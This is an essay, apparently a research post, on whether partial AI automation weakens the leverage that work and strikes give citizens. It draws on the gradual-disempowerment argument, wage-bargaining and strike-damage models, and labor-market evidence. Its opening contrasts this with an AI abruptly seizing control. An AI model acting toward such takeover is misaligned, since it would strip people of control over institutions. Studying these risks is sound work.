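# Whether partial automation erodes the leverage citizens' labor gives them

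## The claim that institutions serve people because they need their work

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as machines replace people step by step. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) contrast this with the scenario AI safety researchers had mostly discussed until then, in which a powerful AI system abruptly seizes control. In their account, people can lose influence without any machine rebelling, because firms, ministries and armies replace them with machines that do the job better or more cheaply. Each replacement makes sense to whoever orders it. By the end, the people running these institutions, if people still run them, have little reason to care what anyone else wants.

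The account depends on the claim that governments and firms now treat people tolerably well in large part because they need them. Governments need people to pay taxes and enforce the law, and firms need staff. AI that did all of this work would remove that reason to treat people well. But AI might take over only some of the work and then stop improving, leaving people with a good deal of necessary work. It isn't clear whether those people would keep enough bargaining power to protect themselves.

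### The argument in six claims

Kulveit and colleagues reason as follows:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments currently produce results that people broadly want, though nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. Two things keep them that way: deliberate human action, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' reliance on human labor and thought.
3. As the systems come to rely less on human labor and thought, both of these supports weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
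4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble spreads. Economic power buys influence over policy, for instance, and favorable policy brings more economic power.
6. If enough systems drift together, people end up unable to command resources or influence events, perhaps even to keep themselves alive. Kulveit and colleagues class that as an existential catastrophe.

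Votes and consumer choices are forms of explicit control, in which people act to get a result they want. Implicit alignment, where "alignment" means how far a system's results match what people want, doesn't require anyone to intend the result. A government that lives on income tax has a reason to keep its people healthy and schooled even if its ministers care nothing for them. Some officers in a human police force will balk at an order to shoot their neighbors. Kulveit and colleagues think this kind of protection is easy to underrate because no society has ever been without it.

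Explicit control probably depends on implicit alignment more than the two labels suggest. Elections work because losing incumbents leave office, and one reason they leave is that officials, soldiers and taxpayers might stop obeying them if they stayed. If governments no longer needed those people's obedience, an election could still take place on schedule without binding anyone.

The premise that institutions serve people because they need their cooperation comes in stronger and weaker forms. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a conference version of the same paper, has a strong one: the alignment of institutions with human interests has been "stable only because of the necessity of human participation". In a weaker form, without the "only", need is one support among several, alongside law, habit and decency. This form is much easier to believe,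 but it makes the conclusion less certain.

### What people can withhold

People cooperate with the state by working, paying taxes, and serving as soldiers, police or officials, and they could in principle refuse to do any of these. The three overlap, since a general strike also cuts tax receipts and a police officer's service is also a job. But automation can reduce a state's need for one kind of cooperation while it still needs another. A state might replace most of its office workers and still need human infantry, or it might tax AI companies so heavily that it no longer needed anyone's income tax but still needed nurses in its hospitals.

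Leverage is the ability to win concessions by credibly threatening to withhold something the other side needs. Each part can fail while the others hold. Farmhands may do work the landowner needs but be unable to threaten a stoppage credibly, because they would go hungry first. Employees may be willing to refuse a tax but unable to withhold it, because their employer has already deducted it from their pay. A union may credibly threaten a strike and still win nothing if machines can do the strikers' work. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage in roughly this last way.

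Leverage is narrower than implicit alignment. A government that schools its people for future tax revenue isn't giving in to a threat, and nobody has to organize to make it build schools. But people can use leverage deliberately once a government no longer wants to treat them well, so leverage matters most to whether they could resist.

### Nearly everything, or only some things

Under partial automation, machines do some tasks more cheaply than people, while other necessary tasks still need people. If the only jobs left were unnecessary ones, which customers enjoyed but could happily live without, people would have work but hardly any leverage. A capability plateau is a hypothetical halt in the growth of AI systems' abilities, after which existing systems may still spread and get cheaper. Partial automation could occur without a plateau, as a stage on the way to more complete automation,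 but a plateau would make it more likely to last.

The best-known statements of the worry mostly skip partial automation. Kulveit and colleagues write of incremental progress, but the conference version of their paper attributes the loss of influence mainly to machines that out-compete people "in almost all societal functions". *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, describes the same danger in a world where AI beats people at "nearly all economic and societal functions". In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht asks whether, under full automation, people would keep the power to defend arrangements that favor them. The "intelligence curse", the idea that governments and firms whose income comes from AI will lose their reason to invest in people, assumes roughly the same level of automation, as does Ben Garfinkel's forecast that democracy may recede.

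Does the argument simply scale down, so that half the automation means half the disempowerment? There are a couple of reasons to doubt it.

The six claims combine the prediction that any drop in institutions' reliance on people weakens people's hold on them with the prediction that people lose that hold altogether. Partial automation doesn't by itself cause the total loss, and it is uncertain whether it even weakens people's hold. Suppose machines take over nine of a process's ten tasks and the tenth still needs a person. Fewer people then have labor to withhold, but whoever does the tenth task can idle all the machines by refusing to work, and the machines may be producing far more than the old workforce did.

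Competition also works differently. Kulveit and colleagues expect institutions that hold on to people to lose out to institutions that don't, which is why they doubt that good intentions would be enough. That pressure is strong wherever the machine is the better worker. Where a task still needs a person, a government that keeps a person in it gives up nothing to its rivals. (Its rivals may find a way to redesign the work so that the task disappears, so the pressure doesn't go away entirely.)

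In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects to the gradual scenarios on different grounds. Jedlička argues that they take uninterrupted technical progress for granted and include only feedback that makes matters worse. Societies in these scenarios move toward disaster without serious opposition, whereas real societies have usually argued over new technologies, organized against them and sometimes changed their course.

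The point about uninterrupted progress is fair, and a good reason to work through the case of a plateau. The point about opposition seems to me too hasty. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and stop the process, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to shape both policy and public opinion. Opponents also need some means of exerting pressure, since a government can wait out a crowd that can only march more easily than one that can stop the trains. Jedlička's expectation of resistance therefore depends on how much leverage people keep.

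### What the partial case has to show

Partial automation would disempower people by the route that Kulveit and colleagues describe only if three conditions are met. The leverage people get from their labor must already have been protecting them. Automation must reduce that leverage by more than the remaining workers' new power makes up for. The leverage that remains must then be too little to protect them.

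If rights rest mostly on something other than the need for labor, people could lose much of their leverage and keep their rights. But any leverage that survived automation would also be less reassuring, since it was never their main protection. Leicht describes a version of this dispute among people thinking about full automation. Optimists expect so much abundance that nobody will need hard leverage to get a share, while pessimists think the need for labor is what prevents a permanent underclass.

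Citizens have too little leverage if they can neither stop a loss of rights nor reverse one that has already happened. Having a job doesn't guarantee enough leverage, since serfs had plenty of work and their lords needed it done. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a survey of the ways AI could end or permanently diminish human civilization, helps clarify the standard. It counts surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of ever regaining it. It defines influence as a practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. People could lack this influence even if they were numerous and prosperous and kept their formal authority.

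By this standard, losing free elections is a serious defeat, but a country may recover from it if its citizens can still mount a general strike. A country that still holds elections may be in more danger than it looks if its citizens have no other leverage when someone cancels them.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* doesn't settle how influence should be spread among people, so the standard leaves open who has to hold the leverage. This becomes a practical problem under partial automation. A few thousand engineers who keep the power grid running might be able to force a government to give in, but they might equally use that power to get themselves a raise. Total leverage could stay high while most citizens had none, and their safety would then depend on how the engineers used theirs.

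### No plateau yet

As of December 2026 AI has not plateaued. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is one of the better gauges for this purpose because it uses real commissions instead of exam questions. It contains 240 projects that human professionals had completed, most of them freelancers on the platform Upwork, including architectural plans, animations, audio production and data analysis. On average, each project had taken 28.9 hours and cost about $630. AI agents (systems that carry out many-step computer tasks on their own) received the same briefs and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the result as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects.

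The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put the best score at 15.8% in 2026, after less than eight months. Some of that gain came from giving the agents up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticize their drafts. The original tests had allowed one hour, according to Brand and Burnham (2026) in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on November 9, reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2. The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the previous version, Fable 5.1, at 17.9% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%.

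Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, work that involves dealing with clients, and work in teams, so a score of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of jobs, or even of remote jobs. Brand and Burnham, who reviewed the index in February 2026 for the research group Epoch AI, argue that even very high scores wouldn't show that AI can take over whole professions, because the projects are clearly specified and lack the complications of ordinary office work. They expect people to spend less time doing such tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, which is more or less the definition of partial automation.

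The work that remains is also not always the work people find hardest. The Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. Current models could finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, yet they couldn't transcribe music or test a real-time video game, which a skilled person does quickly. Long training and high pay therefore don't reliably indicate that a worker will still be hard to replace, and the people left with leverage may not be the ones who have it now.

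A plateau in AI capabilities is therefore a strong assumption. Mazeika and colleagues compare AI with the electronic calculator, which replaced people who did sums for a living but couldn't do the jobs they moved to next. An AI that could do all of today's remote work, they argue, would probably have skills general enough to take on new jobs as they appeared. Physical work may not stay out of reach either. On a simulated robotics test in Anthropic's table, Fable 5.1 scored 27.6% and Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%. Unless capabilities stop improving at some point, a worker whose strike would be ruinous this year may be replaceable by a machine the next. Partial automation would still matter without a plateau, because people would pass through that stage and could use whatever leverage they had then to influence what followed.

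## How much damage a work stoppage can do when some tasks are automated

Workers can demand only so much before an employer would rather do without them. Economists have mostly studied this limit in terms of pay. The same reasoning applies to a government facing a general strike, although a government has more to lose than profits and more ways to retaliate.

### Pay when a machine could do the job

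An outside option is what each side of a bargain gets if the two fail to agree. A worker might fall back on unemployment benefit or another job, and an employer on leaving the post empty until someone else turns up. In the standard model of wage bargaining, the two sides split the joint surplus, which is whatever the job produces beyond the two outside options put together:

pay = u + b × (y − u − v)

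Here y is the value of what the worker produces, u is the worker's outside option, v is the employer's outside option, and b is the fraction of the surplus the worker gets, from 0 to 1.

Suppose a worker produces $100 of value a day and could earn $40 elsewhere, while the employer could get $20 a day from the post without that worker. The surplus is $40, and if they split it evenly, the worker is paid $60. Then a machine comes on the market that would earn the employer $40 a day in the same post, after its own costs. The surplus shrinks to $20 and the worker's pay drops to $50, even though the employer doesn't buy the machine. The employer keeps the worker because it makes $50 a day that way and would make only $40 with the machine.

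A tougher union could raise b, but pay can't go above y − v, because beyond that the employer would prefer the machine. In the example, the machine's availability lowers this ceiling from $80 to $60, even if no one installs it.

Leduc and Liu (2020), in *Robots or Workers?*, built a model of the US labor market around this effect. In the model, a firm with a vacancy faces a random cost of installing a robot. It installs one if the cost is lower than the gain, and otherwise advertises the job. If it finds a worker, the two bargain over the wage with equal bargaining power. If they don't agree, the firm still has the vacancy, whose value includes the chance to automate the job later. Anything that makes automation more attractive therefore lowers the wage the firm will agree to.

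When Leduc and Liu fitted the model to quarterly US data from 1985 to 2018, the threat of automation grew in booms and held pay down when a shortage of workers would normally push it up. The effects on jobs were much weaker in a version where they removed the automation threat and instead halved workers' bargaining weight. In *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, Arnoud (2019) used US survey data and likewise found that the mere possibility of automating a job lowers its wage.

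In the model, automation can also help workers. A vacancy is worth more to a firm that can automate it, so firms create more vacancies, and employment could rise or fall overall.

Leduc and Liu's model is a poor guide to strikes. In it, robots are perfect substitutes for workers, and total output is the sum of what workers and robots produce, so the robots would carry on at full speed if every worker walked out. Real machines often stop when the people around them do. A strike also threatens to remove the whole workforce's contribution at once, rather than the single worker's contribution at stake in an individual pay negotiation. The bargaining formula still applies, but v becomes whatever the employer could produce without any of the workers.

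### What a stoppage costs

How much damage a stoppage does depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can stand in for another. If the elasticity is zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers. If it is infinite, one input can replace the other at a constant rate, as robots replace workers in Leduc and Liu's model. The dividing line is one, below which losing all of either input stops production, however much of the other is left.

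Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, show that an economy made up of many tasks, some done by machines and some by people, behaves like one that combines a single block of machine work with a single block of human work. If output during a stoppage is divided by output before it, the result is:

output during ÷ output before = [(1 − s) + s(1 − w)^((e−1)/e)]^(e/(e−1))

- s is the share of income that went to human tasks before the stoppage, and 1 − s is the share that went to machines.
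- w is the fraction of human work that people withdraw, so 1 − w is the fraction that continues.
- e is the elasticity of substitution between human and machine tasks.

The inner exponent, (e−1)/e, converts amounts of work into contributions that can be added together, and the outer exponent converts the total back into output. Income shares come into it because, in a competitive market, an input earns what a little more of it would add to production. The formula holds the machines fixed and gives nobody time to adjust. (At exactly e = 1 it would require dividing by zero, but it approaches (1 − w)^s, which does the job.)

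An elasticity of 0.5 makes the arithmetic easy, because both exponents become −1 and the formula reduces to 1 ÷ [(1 − s) + s/(1 − w)]. If human tasks earn 60% of income and 90% of human work stops, the bracketed term is 0.4 + 0.6/0.1, or 6.4, so output falls to about 16% of its former level, a loss of 84%. If automation cuts the human share to 20% before the same stoppage, the bracketed term is 0.8 + 0.2/0.1, or 2.8, so output falls to about 36%, a loss of 64%.

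| Stoppage | Elasticity | Output lost if human tasks earn 60% | Output lost if human tasks earn 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of human work | 0.5 | 84% | 64% |
| 90% of human work | 2 | 65% | 25% |
| 10% of human work | 0.5 | 6% | 2% |
| 90%, with stand-ins covering half of it | 0.5 | 33% | 14% |

At the lower elasticity, cutting the human share by two thirds removes less than a quarter of the damage, because the machines that now receive most of the income can't do much without people. Computers also receive a share of income that understates how much output depends on them. According to Jones and Tonetti, the share of US private-sector income paid to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even as computing power grew enormously. Switching off all US computers would still cut the country's output by more than 3%.

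At an elasticity of 2, by contrast, the same cut in labor's share reduces the loss from a stoppage from 65% to 25%. A falling labor share is therefore weak evidence about workers' collective leverage unless we also know how well production could continue with machines alone.

### Small strikes and large ones

For a small stoppage, the elasticity hardly matters. The loss is roughly the human share multiplied by the fraction of human work withdrawn, so it falls about as fast as the share does. When 10% of human work stops, the loss drops from 6% to 2% as the human share drops from 60% to 20%. The *Appendix to “What if?”* (2022), which applied this kind of formula to Germany's possible loss of Russian energy, sets out the approximation. Its correction term grows with the square of the shock and is larger when the elasticity is lower, so low substitutability adds most to the loss in very large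 stoppages.

Even those figures overstate the strikers' leverage, because employers also stop paying them. At a 60% share, a 10% stoppage costs 6.25% of output and saves 6% of output in wages, which leaves the employers almost as well off as before. Workers who earn roughly what they add can't do much harm by leaving in small numbers. Automation therefore takes little leverage from an ordinary small group, which had little to begin with. This calculation is for strikers spread evenly over all human work, however, and a tenth of the workforce that included everyone who runs the power grid could do much more harm.

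In a large stoppage, the wages owners save offset much less of their loss. Suppose 90% of human work stops, the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and those still working get their old pay. If labor's share of income is 60%, strikers give up wages worth 54% of the economy's former output, and the owners of the machines lose about 30% of that output after allowing for the wages they save. If labor's share is 20%, strikers give up only 18% and the owners lose about 46%. By this measure, automation makes a general strike more effective, because the owners' loss per dollar of forgone wages rises from about 56 cents to about $2.60.

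That result depends on almost all workers joining the strike and almost nobody being able to fill in for them. If stand-ins cover half of the work stopped by a 90% strike, 55% of human work continues instead of 10%, and the loss of output in the more automated economy falls from 64% to 14%. Low turnout has the same effect, because output is the same whether the people working are strikebreakers or employees who never walked out. Most of the damage comes from the last workers to leave, so organizers need nearly everyone to join, while the employer can limit the loss with partial and fairly poor cover.

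Stand-ins for striking workers protect an employer more than the whole fall in the human share from 60% to 20% does, and AI could supply them even if it had not taken over any jobs before the strike. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) distinguishes work that computers could do from work that it is profitable to give them. A system that costs too much for everyday use may still be worth running for a month to break a strike, like the uninstalled machine in the bargaining example, but used against a whole workforce. A system that does the job badly might also serve if otherwise nobody would do it.

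People also keep doing some work for reasons that would disappear in an emergency. *Workflows and Automation* describes workers who still do tasks a machine could handle because the practice makes them better at related tasks it can't. Statistics would count all of that as human work earning a human share of income, but in a strike the machine could take over part of it by the next morning. The damage a strike can do depends on how much work AI could cover at short notice, which income shares don't measure.

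The formula also has the remaining tenth of human work spread evenly. A government would hardly leave it like that. It would send whoever was still loyal to the power stations and hospitals and let the rest of the economy go without, so that it might survive a fall in total output that looks unsurvivable on paper. (Strikers can play the same game in reverse, by leaving hospitals staffed to keep the public on their side and stopping everything that the government cares about most.)

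### How long each side can hold out

The table shows rates of loss, so the total damage depends on how long a strike lasts. Stockpiles reduce the damage at first. In the German energy debate, for example, filling gas reserves over the summer could have closed part of the gap left by a cutoff, according to an article on the economics website VoxEU. A factory can stock up on parts before a strike it expects, and a state can store fuel and grain, but little nursing or emergency repair work can be done in advance.

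The *Appendix to “What if?”* notes that production is inflexible in the very short run and adapts over time, as substitution gets easier. For a 90% stoppage in an economy with a 20% human share, raising the elasticity of substitution from 0.5 to 1 cuts the loss of output from 64% to 37%, and raising it to 2 cuts the loss to 25%. A strike is therefore strongest after stocks run out and before the other side has reorganized. Strikers whom hunger forces back to work before stocks run out will have suffered without reaching that point. Reorganizing may not take long if the replacement is software, but it would probably take longer with robots, which have to be built and installed.

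Automation also makes it easier for machine owners to wait out a stoppage. In the 90% stoppage at an elasticity of 0.5, they keep about 24% of their former income if the human share was 60%, and about 42% if it was 20%. The strikers earn nothing in either case and live on savings, strike funds and help from relatives. In the more automated economy, strikers therefore do more harm for each dollar of pay they lose, but their opponents have more to live on during the stoppage. Which of these matters more probably depends on how much the strikers have saved.

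Germany's experience should worry anyone who relies on an input being hard to replace. Before Russia cut off the gas in the summer of 2022, some people predicted that a cutoff would cause economic collapse, while others, including Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, expected costs that were "substantial but manageable". In *The Power of Substitution* (2023), Moll, Schularick and Zachmann found that households and firms had adapted, and concluded that people should not underestimate the adaptability of market economies again.

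Germany's case is good evidence that a modern economy can absorb a partial withdrawal of something essential, but much weaker evidence about a nearly complete withdrawal, such as a general strike could cause. The *Appendix to “What if?”* modeled a loss of up to 30% of Germany's gas, when gas made up about 1.2% of national spending. With that share and an elasticity of 0.1, the stoppage formula gives a fall in output of just under 3% for a 30% loss of gas, and 84% for a 90% loss. An elasticity that low is surely unrealistic for a 90% loss, since people would go to extraordinary lengths to find alternatives.

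### Why pay can rise while labor's share falls

Pay is an unreliable guide to whether automation has weakened workers in general, because it can rise even when labor's share of output falls. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) notes that average pay per hour equals the labor share multiplied by output per hour. If the share falls from 60% to 50% while output per hour rises by 30%, pay goes up by about 8%.

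Autor and Kausik also ask which labor share would maximize wages. A lower share hurts workers directly, but the automation behind it may raise output enough to compensate. They prove that, in a competitive economy where doubling every input doubles output, the wage-maximizing share depends only on capital per worker. They estimate that the actual share is above that level in all 12 rich countries they examined, so further automation would raise average pay. For the US, they attribute about 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share.

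The argument depends on the share falling because of better technology. If it falls because firms have gained market power, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall with it. The uninstalled machine in the bargaining example is closer to that case, because it lowers the worker's pay without raising output. An economy could have both, with installed machines raising average pay and uninstalled ones limiting the increase.

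Pay can also rise under partial automation because the remaining work has become a bottleneck. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model jobs in which the quality of the product equals the qualities of the individual tasks multiplied together. When a machine takes over some of the tasks, the worker can spend the freed time on the others and do them better. These improvements are worth more than before because they multiply the quality of the tasks the machine does well. The workers whose pay rises this way would also be harder to do without.

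But workers can also have high pay and little or no leverage, because pay reflects what one more hour of work adds, while leverage depends on what happens when everyone stops working. Restrepo models an economy where computers can do every kind of work and computing power keeps growing. Average wages end up higher than before the change, as long as computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, but labor's share of income falls toward zero. People still earn wages because each hour they work frees up some scarce computing power. If they all walked out, their employers would save the wages and need only a little computing time to replace them.

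A period of rising pay does not guarantee that pay will keep rising. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, simulate an economy in which AI takes over tasks that people can do remotely and pushes them into physical and in-person work. In their baseline, wages first rise with automation and then fall as more workers crowd into the remaining work. If AI capital doubles every six months, wages rise throughout the period of automation and level off sometime after it ends. Because wages rise at first in both cases, workers could not tell from their pay alone whether a fall would follow.

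Tabarrok (2025), in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, argues that labor's share of income won't fall much. Tabarrok's evidence is that workers still get 50–60% of income, although machines have taken over almost everything people did for a living in 1800. Tabarrok argues that automation makes people richer, so they buy more of what human workers produce, and that it gives each worker more equipment and creates new tasks. If this continues, the drop from 60% to 20% won't happen. Commenters on the essay objected that even if people can always find some work, it might not pay enough to live on. A steady share also wouldn't stop an employer from keeping machines in reserve, which could weaken workers' leverage.

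### Whether machines could manage without people

The argument that strikes would be powerful in a partly automated economy depends on a low elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. They cite estimates from 0.3 to 0.7 for substitution between capital and labor, and argue that tasks must be harder to substitute for one another. Over the years, firms respond to expensive labor partly by moving tasks from people to machines, and the capital–labor estimates include this response. Less substitution is possible while the division of tasks stays fixed, so 0.3 is the better figure for the first days of a strike, before anyone has had time to reassign tasks.

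They also think the falling income share of computers supports a low figure. If computers could easily have replaced everything else, their share of income should have risen as they became far more numerous and powerful. Instead their price fell faster than their use grew, as one would expect if the rest of the economy couldn't grow as fast.

Autor and Kausik estimate a much higher elasticity of 0.92 for the US. If human work accounts for 20% of income and 90% of that work is withdrawn, output falls by about 80% at an elasticity of 0.3 and about 39% at 0.92. Even a 39% loss would be a catastrophe for most governments. With a 60% share, the losses are 88% and 76%. The exact elasticity therefore makes little difference to the power of a general strike today, but it becomes one of the main uncertainties once most income comes from machines.

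Other reasons to believe in bottlenecks don't rely on these estimates. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, points out that nobody wants a cook who follows most of the recipe or a drummer who is mostly on the beat. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a single task limits total output even if the output of every other task is infinite. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that damage to a single link in such an economy can cause very large losses. Jones is thinking of attackers who use AI, but workers can also remove a link by striking.

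Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement about AI and growth to these weak links, which economists consider serious constraints. The same disagreement should extend to strikes. People who expect human bottlenecks to hold back growth for decades should expect the workers in them to be able to threaten damaging strikes for about as long, while people who expect AI to remove the bottlenecks soon should expect those workers to lose that leverage when it does.

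All of this evidence comes from economies whose machines could do only particular tasks. AI systems are much more general, so an elasticity estimated from tractors and mainframes may understate how readily they could substitute for people. Kording and Marinescu therefore use different elasticities for different kinds of work. They assume that AI substitutes well for people in tasks that can be done remotely, which they think may be a large share of the total, given that 60% of workers could telework at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic. They also assume that this "intelligence" work and physical work are complements, so adding more AI brings diminishing returns unless someone can act on its output. They count surgery and classroom teaching as physical work. On these assumptions, a strike by people who work at screens would be fairly easy to cover, unlike one by people who have to work in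 person.

It also matters whether the work left to people is necessary. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing unless there is more of it or its price soars, and gives producing energy, maintaining infrastructure, delivering goods and policing as likely examples. Supplementary work, such as hospitality, the arts and perhaps customer support, is valuable but can stay fixed while everything else grows. In Restrepo's model, computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, and what remains exclusively human is supplementary. "Today, if half of us stopped working, the economy would collapse," Restrepo writes, whereas in that future nobody would miss us. (The stoppage formula gives a fall of about 38% for today, at a 60% share and an elasticity of 0.5.)

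That bleak outcome depends on AI becoming able to do every kind of work. If there is even one task that AI can't do and the rest of production depends on, output is still the product of human and machine work, not their sum, and a complete stoppage of that task remains ruinous. But employers have the strongest reason to automate exactly those tasks.

People might also get little warning before losing their leverage. Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may have to automate several linked tasks together or not at all, even if the machines improve smoothly. Similarly, *Workflows and Automation* finds that automating the first few tasks in a closely linked group changes output very little, while automating the rest changes it a great deal. A workforce could therefore keep nearly all of its leverage for years as machines improve, then lose most of it in one reorganization.

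## What automation has done to pay, unions and bargaining

Economists have had decades to study how industrial robots affected the workers around them, but only a few years to study the effects of AI. The research on robots bears more directly on bargaining, while most of the research on AI concerns who gets hired.

### Robots and above-market pay

In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared US local labor markets with more and less exposure to robots between 1990 and 2007. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. These estimates are weak evidence about bargaining, because wages also fall when employers want less of some kind of work.

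*Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) gets closer to workers' leverage by studying rents, the economists' term for pay above what a worker could get elsewhere. In the bargaining formula, rent is whatever the job pays beyond u. Some workers have rents because a union won them, and others because their employer pays extra to keep them from quitting.

Employers have more reason to automate jobs that pay rents, meaning wages above what the workers could earn elsewhere. Suppose a job pays $30 an hour and the worker could earn $20 in another job. A machine that does the same work for $28 an hour saves the employer $2 an hour, so the employer buys it. The employer would not have bought it at a wage of $20. The worker moves to the $20 job and loses $10 an hour. The net loss is $8 an hour, because the machine uses $28 of resources to free an hour of work worth $20.

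Using US data from 1980 to 2016, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that automation had destroyed a sizable amount of rent. Pay also became more equal within the groups of workers most exposed to automation, as one would expect if machines replaced the best-paid jobs in each group. They attribute 52% of the rise in inequality between groups since 1980 to automation, and a fifth of that 52% to lost rents. They also estimate that waste like that in the $28 example cancelled 60–90% of automation's productivity gains across the economy.

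This is probably the best evidence that automation takes away what workers have bargained for. It also means that a union that raises its members' pay increases what employers gain by replacing them. But the loss of premiums workers had won accounts for only a fifth of the 52%, or about 10%. Most of automation's measured effect on inequality came from weaker demand for some people's work.

### What happened to unions

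Union membership fell in many rich countries over the same decades. In *Robots Replacing Trade Unions*, Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues (2025) assembled new data on Western Europe and concluded that robots had contributed to the decline. In a plain-language summary, they attribute the decline to more workers being in services and other sectors that are hard to organize, rather than to any loss of interest in collective action.

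Balcázar instead argues in *Unions and robots* that automation contributes to the decline of unions more by reducing the incentive to unionize among people who still have jobs than by destroying jobs. That seems plausible, since joining a union is less attractive if a wage demand might prompt the employer to replace workers with machines.

The difference matters for partial automation. If the problem is that people have moved into workplaces with no union tradition, organizers could in principle follow them there, as they once followed workers into factories. But if people who keep their jobs no longer think a union is worth joining, making it easier to organize won't help much. Both could be happening at once.

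Membership is also a rough measure of bargaining power. Only about one French worker in ten belongs to a union, yet collective agreements cover nearly all French employees because the law extends them to non-members. A fall in membership weakens workers' bargaining power much more in the US, where a contract normally covers only the workplaces whose staff voted for a union.

### AI and the hiring of young workers

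The most closely watched evidence on AI comes from the records of ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month, and sorted occupations into fifths by how much of the work a language model could do.

They found no sign of widespread job loss. Employment in these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

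Workers aged 22 to 25 have fared much worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the two most exposed fifths is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed work, and that gap has grown from 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on requests to its model Claude, which separates requests that hand over a task from requests for help with one. Young people's employment fell in occupations where handing over tasks was common. Each additional standard deviation of such requests was associated with a drop of roughly 10%. Requests for help were associated with slightly higher employment among workers over 40.

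Is AI the cause? The authors are careful not to claim so, and there are good reasons for doubt:

- The most exposed occupations employ more graduates. Adjusting for that halves the gap between the most and least exposed fifths, from about 18 percentage points to 9. (The adjustment may remove some of AI's real effect too, if AI is best at what people learn in college.)
- The exposed occupations boomed early in the pandemic and were losing ground before ChatGPT existed. But they were back at roughly their old position by November 2022, and the decline continued for more than three years after that.
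- In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between 2022 and 2024 was only 2.2 points, and the margin of error included zero. The comparable gap in the ADP data was 13.2 points.
- Lambert and Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job postings, found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't reproduce that in their own data.

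Humlum and Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. They found no significant effect of chatbots on either, and ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. But their surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when AI could do far less than it can now.

### Losing jobs without losing bargaining power, and the reverse

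Employment and bargaining power don't always fall together. After an employer cuts its workforce in half, the remaining workers may still be able to shut the workplace down. An employer can also keep everyone on but pay them less because a machine is available to do their work, as Arnoud found.

So far, payroll data point more to lost jobs than to lost bargaining power. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between occupations more and less exposed to AI, and no obvious link between exposure and starting pay for young people who were hired. If employers were using AI as a threat, pay should have been one of the first things to change.

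That evidence is weaker than it looks, however. Base pay leaves out bonuses, overtime and shares, which matter most in the well-paid office jobs that AI affects. Employers also rarely cut salaries, so a weaker bargaining position may take years to show up in them. And among people who stayed with the same employer, base pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed occupations. This was true of older workers as well as younger ones, as one would expect if AI threatened the whole occupation.

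How employers cut back also affects workers' leverage. The gap among young workers opened because firms hired fewer of them, not because firms dismissed more. Departures from exposed jobs fell at least as much as departures from other jobs. Cuts made this way are very hard to resist. People a firm never hired can't strike, and existing staff lose nothing they would notice at first, so a union that would strike over layoffs may not act when the same number of vacancies go unfilled.

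If AI stopped improving, the freeze on junior hiring could eventually strengthen the remaining workers' bargaining position, because firms that trained few juniors in the 2020s would have few experienced workers in the 2030s and would need the ones they had. That shortage may never occur if AI keeps improving.

Call centers show both effects more clearly than most industries. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts the industry's worldwide headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount was lower than a year earlier in each of the latest eight quarterly readings, but in none of the previous 62, which go back to 2009. In middle-income countries, call center jobs grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT appeared, then fell behind.

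Workers who leave mostly don't do well. According to Revelio Labs, only 10.8% of those who change jobs in these countries move into technical support, customer success, software or data work, where median pay rises by 7–13%. Half move into clerical work, sales or a different kind of customer service, where they usually earn less. Everyone still on the phones therefore has worse alternatives to their current job, including people whose jobs are in no immediate danger.

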